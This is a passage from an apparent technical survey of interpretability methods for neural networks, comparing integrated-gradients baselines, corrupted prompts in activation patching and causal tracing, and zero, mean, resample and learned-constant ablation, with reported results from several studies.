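In a language model, a baseline has to supply an embedding for each token. A zero embedding never occurs in training, and a zero baseline favours tokens with long embedding vectors, which lie farther from it. A padding token, which fills short inputs up to a common length, is a real token, but models normally ignore its positions, so its embedding may have had little or no training. A mask token is closer to a missing word, because models such as BERT learn to predict the word it covers, but it also leads the model to predict that word from context. GPT-2 has neither a mask nor a padding token. With any of these baselines, the straight line to a word's embedding passes through vectors that match no word. Sarpong and Commey list a paraphrase of the sentence as another possible baseline, which would test the sentence's wording more than its meaning.

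### How much the choice matters

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, used 500 ImageNet photos and the classifier ResNet18 to measure how the baseline affects attribution quality. Their quality score is the result of an insertion test minus the result of a deletion test, so higher is better. The deletion test replaces pixels with a fill value, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and tracks how quickly the model's confidence falls. The insertion test starts with only fill values and restores the highest-scoring pixels first.

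| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Guided IG builds its path step by step, changing the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Spectral IG, proposed by Kim and colleagues, separates the difference between the image and the baseline into components and adds the largest ones first, which tends to introduce broad structure before fine detail.

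Ordinary IG scores almost twice as high with a blurred baseline as with zeros. Spectral IG's score varies much less and has the highest average over the three baselines, so these results support the claim that it is more robust. But its lead over ordinary IG shrinks from 0.19 with zeros to 0.01 with blur, and Guided IG scores highest with the mean. The paper's main comparison uses zeros for all three methods, the setting where Spectral IG's lead is largest. Similar quality scores also don't mean that a method highlights the same pixels with each baseline.

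*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) found far less sensitivity to the baseline. The method estimates how much a concept, such as "striped", contributes to a class, such as "zebra". It applies IG to a layer's feature maps, the grids of activations inside an image network, normally with a baseline of zeros. The paper also tested the mean feature map of random images, and noise with matching statistics. For five pairs of concepts and classes, with 200 images each, in seven layers of three networks, it ranked the images by concept score under each baseline. It compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical. Rankings from the zero baseline had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with those from the mean and 0.97 to 0.98 with those from noise.

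These results don't contradict those of Kim and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. De Santis and colleagues ranked images by one pooled score rather than ranking pixels within an image. In a linear model, changing the baseline can't change how images rank by a single feature's score. In the earlier example $3a + 2b$, moving the baseline for $b$ from 0 to 3 lowers the score of $b$ by 6 for every input, so the inputs stay in the same order, although the order of $a$ and $b$ within an input may reverse.

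Two features of Visual-TCAV probably add to the stability. First, it weights the IG scores by a map of where the concept appears, and this map doesn't depend on the baseline. Second, it applies IG inside the network, where zero is a more natural value. After a ReLU, zero means a unit has not detected its pattern, whereas a zero pixel may be a meaningful black one. Closeness to the output seems less important, since the correlation for the mean baseline was about as high in the earliest of the seven layers as in the last.

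### Can a quality score pick the baseline?

Deletion tests also need a reference value to fill the deleted pixels, and the score can depend on whether that value matches the baseline. Choosing the baseline with the best deletion score can therefore be misleading. Sturmfels and colleagues tested several baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images, filling the deleted pixels with either the mean or a blurred copy. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most others, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test also used blur.

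The linear example, $3a + 2b$ at $(2, 4)$, shows why. If the deletion test replaces inputs with zeros, replacing $b$ first lowers the output faster, so the best attribution ranks $b$ first, as IG does with a zero baseline. If the test instead uses 0 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, the best attribution ranks $a$ first, as IG does with that baseline, because replacing $a$ now lowers the output more. In any linear model, IG gets the best possible result on a deletion test with fixed fill values when its baseline uses the same values.

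Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for two kinds of fill in *Back to the Baseline*. When deleted features are set to zero in a linear model, gradient times input and IG from a zero baseline give the best deletion order. When random noise is added to the deleted features instead, the expected change depends only on the slopes, and they conclude that the plain gradient is best. The noise proof appears to get the direction wrong. The noise runs from 0 to 1, so adding it to a feature with a positive slope raises the output, and the best deletion order would start with the lowest slope. This order still doesn't depend on the features' own values, so the best ranking differs between the two tests.

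In a test of more than 15 attribution methods on the image classifier ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photos, the methods' deletion ranking changed substantially with the fill used to replace deleted pixels. The fills included constant colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. Because the ranking depends on the fill, someone could choose one that favours a particular method.

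The insertion ranking was much more stable on ResNet50, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, so the test mostly measured how the network handles such images. The insertion ranking was less stable on a vision transformer. Picard and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, using ten fills and 12 methods, and the ranking still depended on the fill. Kim and colleagues use the same kind of difference, so their table depends on the test's fill as well as on the baselines they varied.

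Picard and colleagues look for a fill that removes information without producing images unlike the training data. They measure information removal by the drop in the model's logits, and dissimilarity by the distance to the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. The standard fills do well on one measure at the expense of the other. Most of them also fail a simple check, because the network often confidently predicts a class for an image made only of the fill.

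The paper's own fill is an image optimised to zero the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, so that only the final layer's biases contribute to the logits. Its frequency content matches the dataset average, which makes it look more natural. It gives a better trade-off than the standard fills, but both measures favour it by design, because zero activations remove nearly all evidence from the logits and limit the distance to the nearest training image. The better trade-off doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is right. The fill also looks very different from one network to another, so comparing two networks would require two references.

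Filling a deleted region with a realistic generated background can restore the evidence that the deletion was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. If a deletion test removes the snow, the generator is likely to replace it with more snow.

One way to avoid an arbitrary fill is to retrain the network on the highest-ranked features, as in the particle-physics study. However, this measures how useful the features are to a new network, which may differ from how the original network used them. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first, a retrained network can do just as well with the second.

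Another test is whether the attributions fall on the object in the photo. Kim and colleagues checked this with hand-drawn boxes around objects, and Spectral IG came first on two of three networks. The test assumes that the network relies on the object. Sturmfels and colleagues give a counterexample with handwritten digits, where the brightness of the top left corner reveals the correct answer. The network relied heavily on that corner, and expected gradients highlighted it. A simple edge detector highlighted the digit instead, so it would have scored better on this kind of test.

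## Name swaps, random tokens and Gaussian noise as corrupted prompts

A corrupted prompt is a specific alternative to the clean prompt, whereas a baseline is meant to represent missing information. With a corrupted prompt, the scores explain why the model's output differs on the two prompts.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that represent the prompt's language. Comparing a prompt that ends in "the city of" with one that ends in "the country of" locates the components that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which applies activation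 patching to multiple-choice questions, notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

The comparison can't reveal components that depend only on what the two prompts share, because the displacement in their activations is zero. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" as the clean prompt and "Joe Biden is the leader of" as the corrupted one, patching won't find components that detect that the subject is a political leader or that the answer should be a country. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the same limit for tests of whole circuits. Replacing activations with those from another prompt removes the information that varies between prompts and keeps what is constant, so the task a circuit has to perform depends on the replacement.

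### One sentence under three corruptions

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is a good test case because Wang and colleagues have described the circuit behind it. They sort its 26 heads into seven classes:

- Previous-token heads copy the first "John" to the token after it.
- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads act at the second "John" and write down where the first one was.
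- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the repeated subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence.
- Name mover heads attend to the names and copy one of them to the output. The S-inhibition heads steer them away from "John", so they copy "Mary".
- Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- Backup name movers take over when the name movers are missing.

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared.

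**Swapping the repeated name.** The second clause becomes "Mary gave a drink to". Both signals reverse, because the repeated name is now "Mary" and its first occurrence is two tokens earlier. The outputs of the duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads can therefore all change. The previous-token heads act at "went", before the altered word, so their output there does not change and scores zero. Components that only detect that some name is repeated also score zero.

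A corrupted prompt can use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar and the positions of the names stay the same, but every name is replaced and none is repeated. The outputs of all seven classes of heads can change, including those of the previous-token heads. Wang and colleagues took their replacement values from prompts like this because values from sentences of the original type would still contain the information that a name is repeated.

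A component with a nonzero displacement can still score near zero, and here the score depends on the direction of patching. Restoring clean S-inhibition outputs in the corrupted run lets the name movers attend to the right position, but the name there is "Alice". Only heads that carry the name "Mary" can raise the "Mary" logit much. If corrupted S-inhibition outputs are instead inserted into the clean run, the name movers may copy the wrong name, because "Mary" and "John" are both available.

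**Gaussian noise.** The researcher adds random numbers to the embedding of the second "John", so the vector no longer matches any word. The model loses the name, the fact that it was repeated, and possibly the fact that a name was there. The heads that score after a name swap can also score here, as can any head that reads this position for another purpose, such as grammar. If the researcher also adds noise to the names in the first clause, the previous-token heads can score too.

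| Corruption | Information that changes | Information that stays | Circuit heads that can differ where they act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Which name is repeated and where it first appeared | The first clause; that a name is repeated; that a name comes next | All except previous-token heads |
| Three unrelated names | All the names; whether one is repeated | The grammar and positions of the names; that a name comes next | All |
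| Noise on the second "John" | Whether that position holds a recognisable word | The first clause | All except previous-token heads, plus heads outside the circuit |

Wang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. In the clean run, they replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with values from several kinds of altered sentence. When the altered sentence had the first occurrence of the repeated name in a different place, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads. When the altered sentence had a different repeated name in the same places, it fell less than 8% as much. A researcher who tried only the second alteration could conclude that the duplicate-token and induction heads hardly matter.

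The S-inhibition heads respond to changes in both names and position, but more to position. The logit difference was 3.55 with the heads' clean outputs. Replacing these with outputs from sentences that had random names in the same positions reduced it to 2.45, while reversing only the position signal reduced it to −0.99. Reversing both signals, as the name swap does, reduced it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

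### Gaussian noise in causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the noise method to find where a model recalls facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues call the method causal tracing. A typical prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", with the answer "Seattle". They add noise to the embeddings of all tokens in the subject, "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. They then restore clean activations one place at a time and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

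Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, with ten noise samples each. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. They restored MLPs and attention ten neighbouring layers at a time, because single layers had little effect. At the same token, restoring MLPs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

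The pattern held when they also added noise to the token after the subject, and when they drew the noise from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real token embeddings. With much weaker noise, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs was too small to measure. All these variants replaced the subject with something unreadable, so the tests couldn't show whether the same layers distinguish one landmark from another.

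### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this noise with token replacement, which swaps a word or number for a similar one. The largest model they tested had 6 billion parameters, so the study is now mainly of historical interest as a test of models, but it shaped later practice. They used exact activation patching, restoring clean activations in the corrupted run, so the differences they found can't come from a linear approximation.

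They used the same noise level as Meng and colleagues and applied both corruptions to the same tokens. The replacements kept the prompt the same length. For the factual task, they built 145 pairs of prompts, and either prompt in a pair could serve as the corrupted version of the other.

| Task | Model | Token replacement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | GPT-2 XL | Another subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower | Noise gave a peak in the MLPs 2 to 5 times as high |
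| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | The other name for the second occurrence of the repeated one | Noise found one more helpful head, and made another look harmful with some metrics |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | "01" for the last two digits of the start year | Noise gave scattered results |
| Python documentation | A 4-layer model without MLPs | A random word for the argument name that the model should supply | Noise flagged more heads with the logit difference |
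| Arithmetic | GPT-J | Random numbers for both numbers in the problem | Replacement gave a sharper peak for addition and subtraction |

The results on the factual task cast doubt on the most influential result of causal tracing. Restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt with noise, but a much weaker one when they swapped in another subject's name, whichever metric they used. They found the same contrast in GPT-2 large. Noise doesn't always exaggerate a peak, though. In addition and subtraction, token replacement concentrated the effects up to four times as strongly as noise did, and in multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same results.

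For the indirect-object sentences, Zhang and Nanda tested every head on 500 prompts and counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. All the heads they found belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit, but most of the circuit stayed below the threshold. Writing 9.6 for head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero, the results with the logit difference were:

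| Corruption | Heads found |
|---|---|
| Name swap | Induction head 5.5; S-inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; name mover 9.9; negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 |
| Noise on the same name | The same seven, plus duplicate-token head 3.0 |
| Random names in the first clause only | Name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0; negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 |
| Noise on both names in the first clause | The same five |

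With this metric, which names were corrupted mattered more than whether they were replaced or noised. The two methods shared seven of eight heads when applied to the second "John", and all five when applied to the first clause. But the name swap and the random first-clause names shared only three of nine heads. The S-inhibition heads are missing from the last two rows, as expected from the direction of patching. Once "Mary" and "John" are removed from the first clause, restoring a signal about which position to avoid can't recover "Mary".

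Replacement and noise agreed less when other metrics were used. With the probability of the right answer as the metric, the name swap and noise found nine heads between them, but only four in common. Part of the reason is that the swap lowers the probability of "Mary" to about 0.03, so a harmful head can reduce it by at most another 0.03. Negative name mover 11.10 reduced it by 0.022 and missed the threshold. Noise left the probability at about 0.13, so the same head could reduce it further. With three unrelated names, the probability falls to 0.0005 and the metric detects neither negative name mover, though the logit difference still can.

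On the Greater-Than task, Gaussian noise and token replacement both found heads 7.10, 9.1 and 10.4 with the logit difference, so Zhang and Nanda's description of the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint seems too strong for that metric. But the noise results look unreliable. They left out head 8.11, which token replacement found with every metric and which earlier studies also place in the circuit. Noise also gave head 6.1 a negative effect with the logit difference and a positive one with probability.

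Zhang and Nanda prefer token replacement because they suspect that noise produces activations unlike any the model met in training. They give three pieces of evidence from the indirect-object task, which they call tentative:

- Head 0.10 helps to detect the repeated name in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but with noise it looked harmful. It is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.
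- On clean prompts the name movers give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a name swap they attend just as selectively, with the names' roles reversed. With noise they split their attention, giving 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John".
- Restoring the clean values that the S-inhibition heads copy brought the logit difference all the way back after a name swap (1.04, where 1 is the clean run), but only about halfway with noise (0.49).

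The split attention is weak evidence, because a working circuit should also split its attention evenly when no name is repeated. Replacing the second "John" with a third name would be a fairer comparison, since it also removes the repetition but leaves an ordinary sentence. The incomplete recovery is more convincing, although the noise may have kept the S-inhibition heads from attending to the second name, in which case they would copy less of the restored information.

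Even if noise causes no damage of this kind, the two methods can disagree. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum keeps what the two landmarks have in common, so the scores can only reflect what distinguishes them. Noise removes the shared information too. An MLP that detects that the subject is a landmark could therefore matter a lot with noise and very little with the Colosseum. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible, and noise where no similar word of the right length exists, but they don't claim that the noise results are illusory.

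### The case for each kind of corruption

The main advantages of matched prompts are that the model processes two ordinary inputs and the researcher knows what differs between them. Patching still mixes activations from different runs, so the combination may be unusual for the model even when both prompts are natural. Heimersheim and Nanda claim only that matched prompts tend to cause less of this problem than other replacements.

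The main drawback is the work of constructing the pairs. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) generates its prompts separately for each model's tokenizer because every substituted name must remain a single token. In its verb-agreement task, a sentence contains a distracting noun that differs in number from the subject. The corrupted prompt changes the number of both nouns, so the correct verb changes but the nouns still differ in number. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses three unrelated names for all its indirect-object sentences and makes a minimal change that preserves length for its other tasks.

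*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, can generate some of these pairs automatically by replacing a named person or place with another of the same type. It can also paraphrase a prompt or add a distraction, but it uses those changes only to test a finished circuit. If both prompts have the same answer, attribution patching has no difference in output to explain.

The results also depend on the template. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 samples of one task, written in different templates, and the circuits overlapped little between templates. A swap within one template may therefore identify the components that handle that wording, and the model may use others for a different wording of the same task.

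Gaussian noise requires neither a template nor a second answer, so a researcher can apply it to any prompt in which the important tokens are known, without matching lengths. But without a second answer, the logit difference is harder to define, and Zhang and Nanda had to borrow the wrong answer from the replacement prompt. Results also depend on the noise amplitude. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used can leave the model able to recover the right answer. Attribution patching has a further problem at the noisy embedding itself. The displacement there is the noise with its sign reversed, which averages to zero over many samples. If the gradient is taken at the clean run, the average score is therefore also zero, however important the word is.

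Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently, but it is still used to study factual recall. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied it to Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and to LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. In all four models, restoring early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token had a strong effect, as in GPT-2 XL, though the peak was weaker and more spread out in LLaDA and Dream.

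Park and Jo also multiplied activations by gradients, which implicitly uses zero as the reference, and separately disabled MLPs. Both analyses identified the same region, which is decent evidence that noise alone did not determine the peak's location, but they don't show how high the peak would be if another subject's name replaced the noise.

Recent work uses more varied contrasts between matched prompts. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) applied attribution patching to 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They paired problems such as "44 + 22 =" with "44 − 22 =", wrote each pair in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, and dropped pairs whose prompts split into different numbers of tokens. They measured how strongly the model preferred its own answer to the addition over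 its own answer to the subtraction, so the metric also worked for problems the model got wrong.

For each format, de Varda and colleagues kept the 1% of MLP units with the highest scores. The Jaccard index between the digit and word circuits was 0.145 in English, 0.078 in Spanish and 0.069 in Italian. The models' accuracy was also highest in English and lowest in Italian. Across models, overlap correlated with accuracy in English (0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the Italian correlation of 0.47 was not statistically significant.

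These circuits are for choosing between addition and subtraction, which is only part of arithmetic. A unit that represents only the size of a number has little displacement, because both prompts contain the same numbers. In their arithmetic task, Zhang and Nanda instead changed the numbers and kept the operation. The two studies would therefore probably find partly different components even in the same model.

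In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) built matched inputs for protein models, which predict a hidden amino acid from the rest of the sequence. The hidden amino acid belongs to a segment that occurs twice, so the model can copy it from the other occurrence. The corrupted input replaces every amino acid in that occurrence with the one that most readily substitutes for it in evolution. Neurons that respond to a whole group of similar amino acids may change little under this corruption, so their scores could understate their role. Pomerants and colleagues compared four kinds of corrupted input and found circuits that shared a core of components. The choice of corruption affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it suggested.

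Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several corrupted prompts. Their example is a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron combines the two words. If random words replace both, patching can find the head and the neuron but doesn't show which word each one depends on. Changing one word at a time shows this. They suggest small changes like these while exploring. To confirm a proposed circuit, they suggest a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

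*Beyond Patching* tries to rank components without corrupted prompts. It averages gradients with respect to the model's weights over several paraphrases of each prompt, to reduce the influence of wording. It then looks for a few directions that account for most of the gradients in each layer, and ranks heads and MLP matrices by their share in those directions. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings did about as well as those from EAP and its variants, or better. However, the evaluation still uses corrupted prompts, because it replaces the activations of the highest-ranked components with corrupted ones and measures how much the output changes.

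## Zero, mean and learned replacement values inside the network

A matched prompt supplies a replacement value for every activation, but many behaviours have no natural second prompt, so researchers have to choose the value some other way. They then ablate a component, which means overwriting its output with the chosen value, and measure how much worse the model does.

### Four replacement values

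There are four common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over the prompts of the task.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another prompt, drawn at random from the same task.
- Optimal ablation uses a learned constant, the one that does the least damage on average.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. Write $F(x)$ for the model's output on prompt $x$, and $F(x; a)$ for its output when the component has the value $a$. The learned constant minimizes the expected loss over the task's prompts $D$:

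$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x; a),\, F(x)\big)\big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the ablated model's output differs from the full model's, for instance by KL divergence. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson initialize it to the mean and optimize it by gradient descent.

All four are "total ablations" because the replacement carries no information about the current prompt. Using a value from a counterfactual prompt is only a partial ablation, since that prompt shares most of its words with the clean one.

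To see how the choices differ, suppose a component has the value 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half. The model outputs the square of that value, and the loss is the squared difference in output.

| Replacement | Value | Output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Mean | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Resample | 1 or 3 at random | 1 or 9 | 32 |
| Optimal | $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ | 5 | 16 |
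| Counterfactual that swaps the two values | 3 or 1 | 9 or 1 | 64 |

Resampling always inserts one of the component's two actual outputs, but half the time it is the wrong one. The optimal constant lies between the two outputs, at a value the component never produces.

### The case for the learned constant

Li and Janson ask how well the model could do a task without the component. They argue that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes the component's information about the prompt, and only this harm reflects the component's importance. It may also "spoof" later layers by inserting false information, so that the model may treat the prompt as a different one or receive a mixture of signals that did not occur in training.

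Every total ablation deletes all of the component's information about the prompt. If two of them give different losses, the extra loss must come from spoofing, so the lowest loss is the best estimate of importance. The learned constant always achieves this lowest loss. By definition, no other constant gives a lower one, and a random replacement can't either, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, which is never below the smallest of them. In the example, always using 1 and always using 3 both give a loss of 32, and so does drawing one of them at random.

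On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson measured the loss from ablating each attention head and MLP block. For the median component, the loss with the learned constant was 33.0% of the loss with the mean, 17.7% of the loss with resampling and 11.1% of the loss with zeros. If their argument is right, spoofing causes most of the loss in a typical zero ablation.

They also compared these methods with counterfactual prompts containing unrelated names. Learned constants produced the component ranking closest to the counterfactual one, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zeros. This suggests that learned constants could replace counterfactual values on tasks without matched prompts, though the comparison covers one task in one small model.

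For whole circuits, Li and Janson searched for the best circuit under each replacement rule. With 1,000 edges on the same task, the loss with learned constants was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with the mean and 88% lower than with resampling. Learned constants also narrowed the gap between the hand-built circuit from Wang and colleagues and the best circuits found. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built one, while under the other rules even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson conclude that the hand-built circuit was close to optimal and that spoofing had hidden this. Another possible explanation for the narrower gap is that constants fitted to each circuit make up for some of what a worse circuit lacks.

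Li and Janson also tried a learned constant in causal tracing, replacing the subject's embeddings with it instead of adding Gaussian noise. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the peak with noise was 20.2%. Restoring groups of layers centred on layers 15–23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore separates important layers from unimportant ones more sharply. But they fitted it to make restoration work as well as possible, so the fitting may account for some of the higher peak, even though they measured the peak on held-out prompts.

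### Objections to calling it canonical

Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as, in a certain sense, the canonical choice. Their proof is sound, but it depends on reading "without the component" as "without the component's information about the prompt". If a head writes the same vector on every prompt of a task, perhaps one that signals that a name comes next, the learned constant is that vector. The head then gets an importance of zero even if the model would fail without it. Mean and resample ablation miss the head for the same reason, so of the four choices only zero ablation could detect it.

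The constant also depends on the task's prompts. If we add prompts where the next word isn't a name, the head's output may vary, and the head may become important. A researcher who uses optimal ablation still chooses the constant indirectly, by picking the prompts and the loss.

A more practical worry is that learned constants are extra trained parameters, which can supply anything that all the prompts have in common. A circuit may therefore look complete when the constants are providing part of what it should compute. They can't provide information about whether "Mary" or "John" is right on a particular prompt, because they don't vary between prompts. Li and Janson also accept that some spoofing may remain, since every possible value might convey something to later layers.

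Attribution scores have another problem: the minimum loss is unique, but more than one constant may achieve it. In the example, $-\sqrt{5}$ gives the same output as $\sqrt{5}$ and therefore the same loss. At a clean value of 3 the slope is 6, so attribution patching gives a score of about 4.6 with $\sqrt{5}$ and 31.4 with $-\sqrt{5}$, although the exact effect is 4 in both cases. The argument for optimal ablation determines which loss to report, but not always which constant to use as the reference in the formula.

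### The benchmark comparison

Li and Janson considered EAP incompatible with optimal ablation. The best constant for one component depends on which other components the researcher ablates, and fitting new constants for every candidate circuit would take too long. They instead used a search method that learns the circuit and the constants together.

Mueller and colleagues tried a simpler combination in their benchmark, running EAP with a constant learned in advance for each component in place of its output on the corrupted prompt. They compared these constants with mean values and with counterfactual values, which for the indirect-object task came from a prompt with a third name in the second clause. They trained the constants to minimize the ordinary prediction loss on the task, whereas Li and Janson train theirs to match the full model's output.

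The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots it against size. It reports two numbers from this curve:

- The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better.
- The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and a circuit can gain by outperforming the full model.

Both numbers are averages over the whole range of circuit sizes. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with up to 2% of the edges, and those sizes make up only a fiftieth of that range.

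Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to implement a known circuit, which let them check directly whether EAP ranks the true edges above the others. The score is the probability that a random true edge outranks a random other edge, so guessing should give 0.5.

| Test | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
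| Distance, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Distance, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Performance ratio, GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 0.29 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Performance ratio, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Known circuit, true edges ranked higher | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual values look best by distance, beating the mean in all 11 combinations of model and task on the public test set. But the benchmark tests every circuit by replacing the edges outside it with counterfactual values, which favours circuits found with the same values, much as a deletion test favours a matching baseline. Mueller and colleagues expected the result partly for this reason. They also say that counterfactual values isolate the difference between the paired prompts more precisely.

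On the model with a known circuit, the score doesn't depend on how well a circuit runs with counterfactual values around it, and the advantage of counterfactual values disappears. They scored 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the mean and 0.77 for the learned constants. The large gap on GPT-2 therefore doesn't hold for every way of judging a circuit.

This is much weaker evidence that the mean is better. The model has six layers of four heads each and was trained to use a simplified version of one circuit for one task. Ordinary models may spread the same task over many more components. The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance. Exact activation patching of each edge scored 0.28 with counterfactual values, although EAP, which is meant to approximate it, scored 0.73. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have suffered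 from using fewer examples. Without a firmer explanation, we can't rank the three references from this one model.

For indirect objects in Qwen-2.5, EAP with counterfactual values had a performance ratio no better than that of a random ranking, even though the test used the same values. The mean and the learned constants did far better. On a private test set, the learned constants still led the counterfactual values, 0.75 to 0.27, but the mean fell to 0.34. The problem was probably EAP's single gradient rather than the counterfactual prompts, since exact patching scored 1.21 with those prompts and EAP-IG scored 1.63.

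### Two checks with mean ablation

The replacement value can also affect conclusions about circuits that a researcher has already found. Li and Subramani used zero ablation to remove circuits for six tasks in five models and measured the fall in accuracy. Removing a circuit made of attention heads and MLP blocks hurt other tasks about as much as its own, so these circuits were not specific to their tasks. Circuits made of MLP neurons were much more specific.

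Because zero is an arbitrary value for a component, they repeated the tests with mean ablation, using averages over the task's corrupted prompts computed separately for each token position. The table shows two measures, averaged over models and tasks. Necessity is the fall in accuracy from removing a task's circuit minus the fall from removing a random set of the same size and type, as a fraction of the original accuracy. The specificity gap is the fall in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average fall from removing another task's circuit, in percentage points. RelP (relevance patching) is a variant of attribution patching with a modified backward pass.

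| Circuits | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The conclusions hold under both rules. Across pairs of tasks, the drops in accuracy under the two rules had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and of 0.86 (EAP-IG) and 0.80 (RelP) for neurons. Individual values changed more. For example, the necessity of the RelP neuron circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.49 to 0.36.

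The check covers only the replacement value used in the test. Li and Subramani kept the circuits they had found with corrupted prompts, so searching with a different reference might still have produced different circuits.

*Circuit Condensation* trains a small add-on to a model so that a behaviour runs through fewer edges. Edges outside the circuit carry activations from a corrupted prompt. The paper avoids zeros because they could make an edge look important merely by giving the model unfamiliar activations.

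In the docstring task, the model must supply the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. With corrupted activations outside the circuit, the final circuits for Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B were 97–100% accurate. Under mean ablation, accuracy was 0% for a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B, but 92% for a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B.

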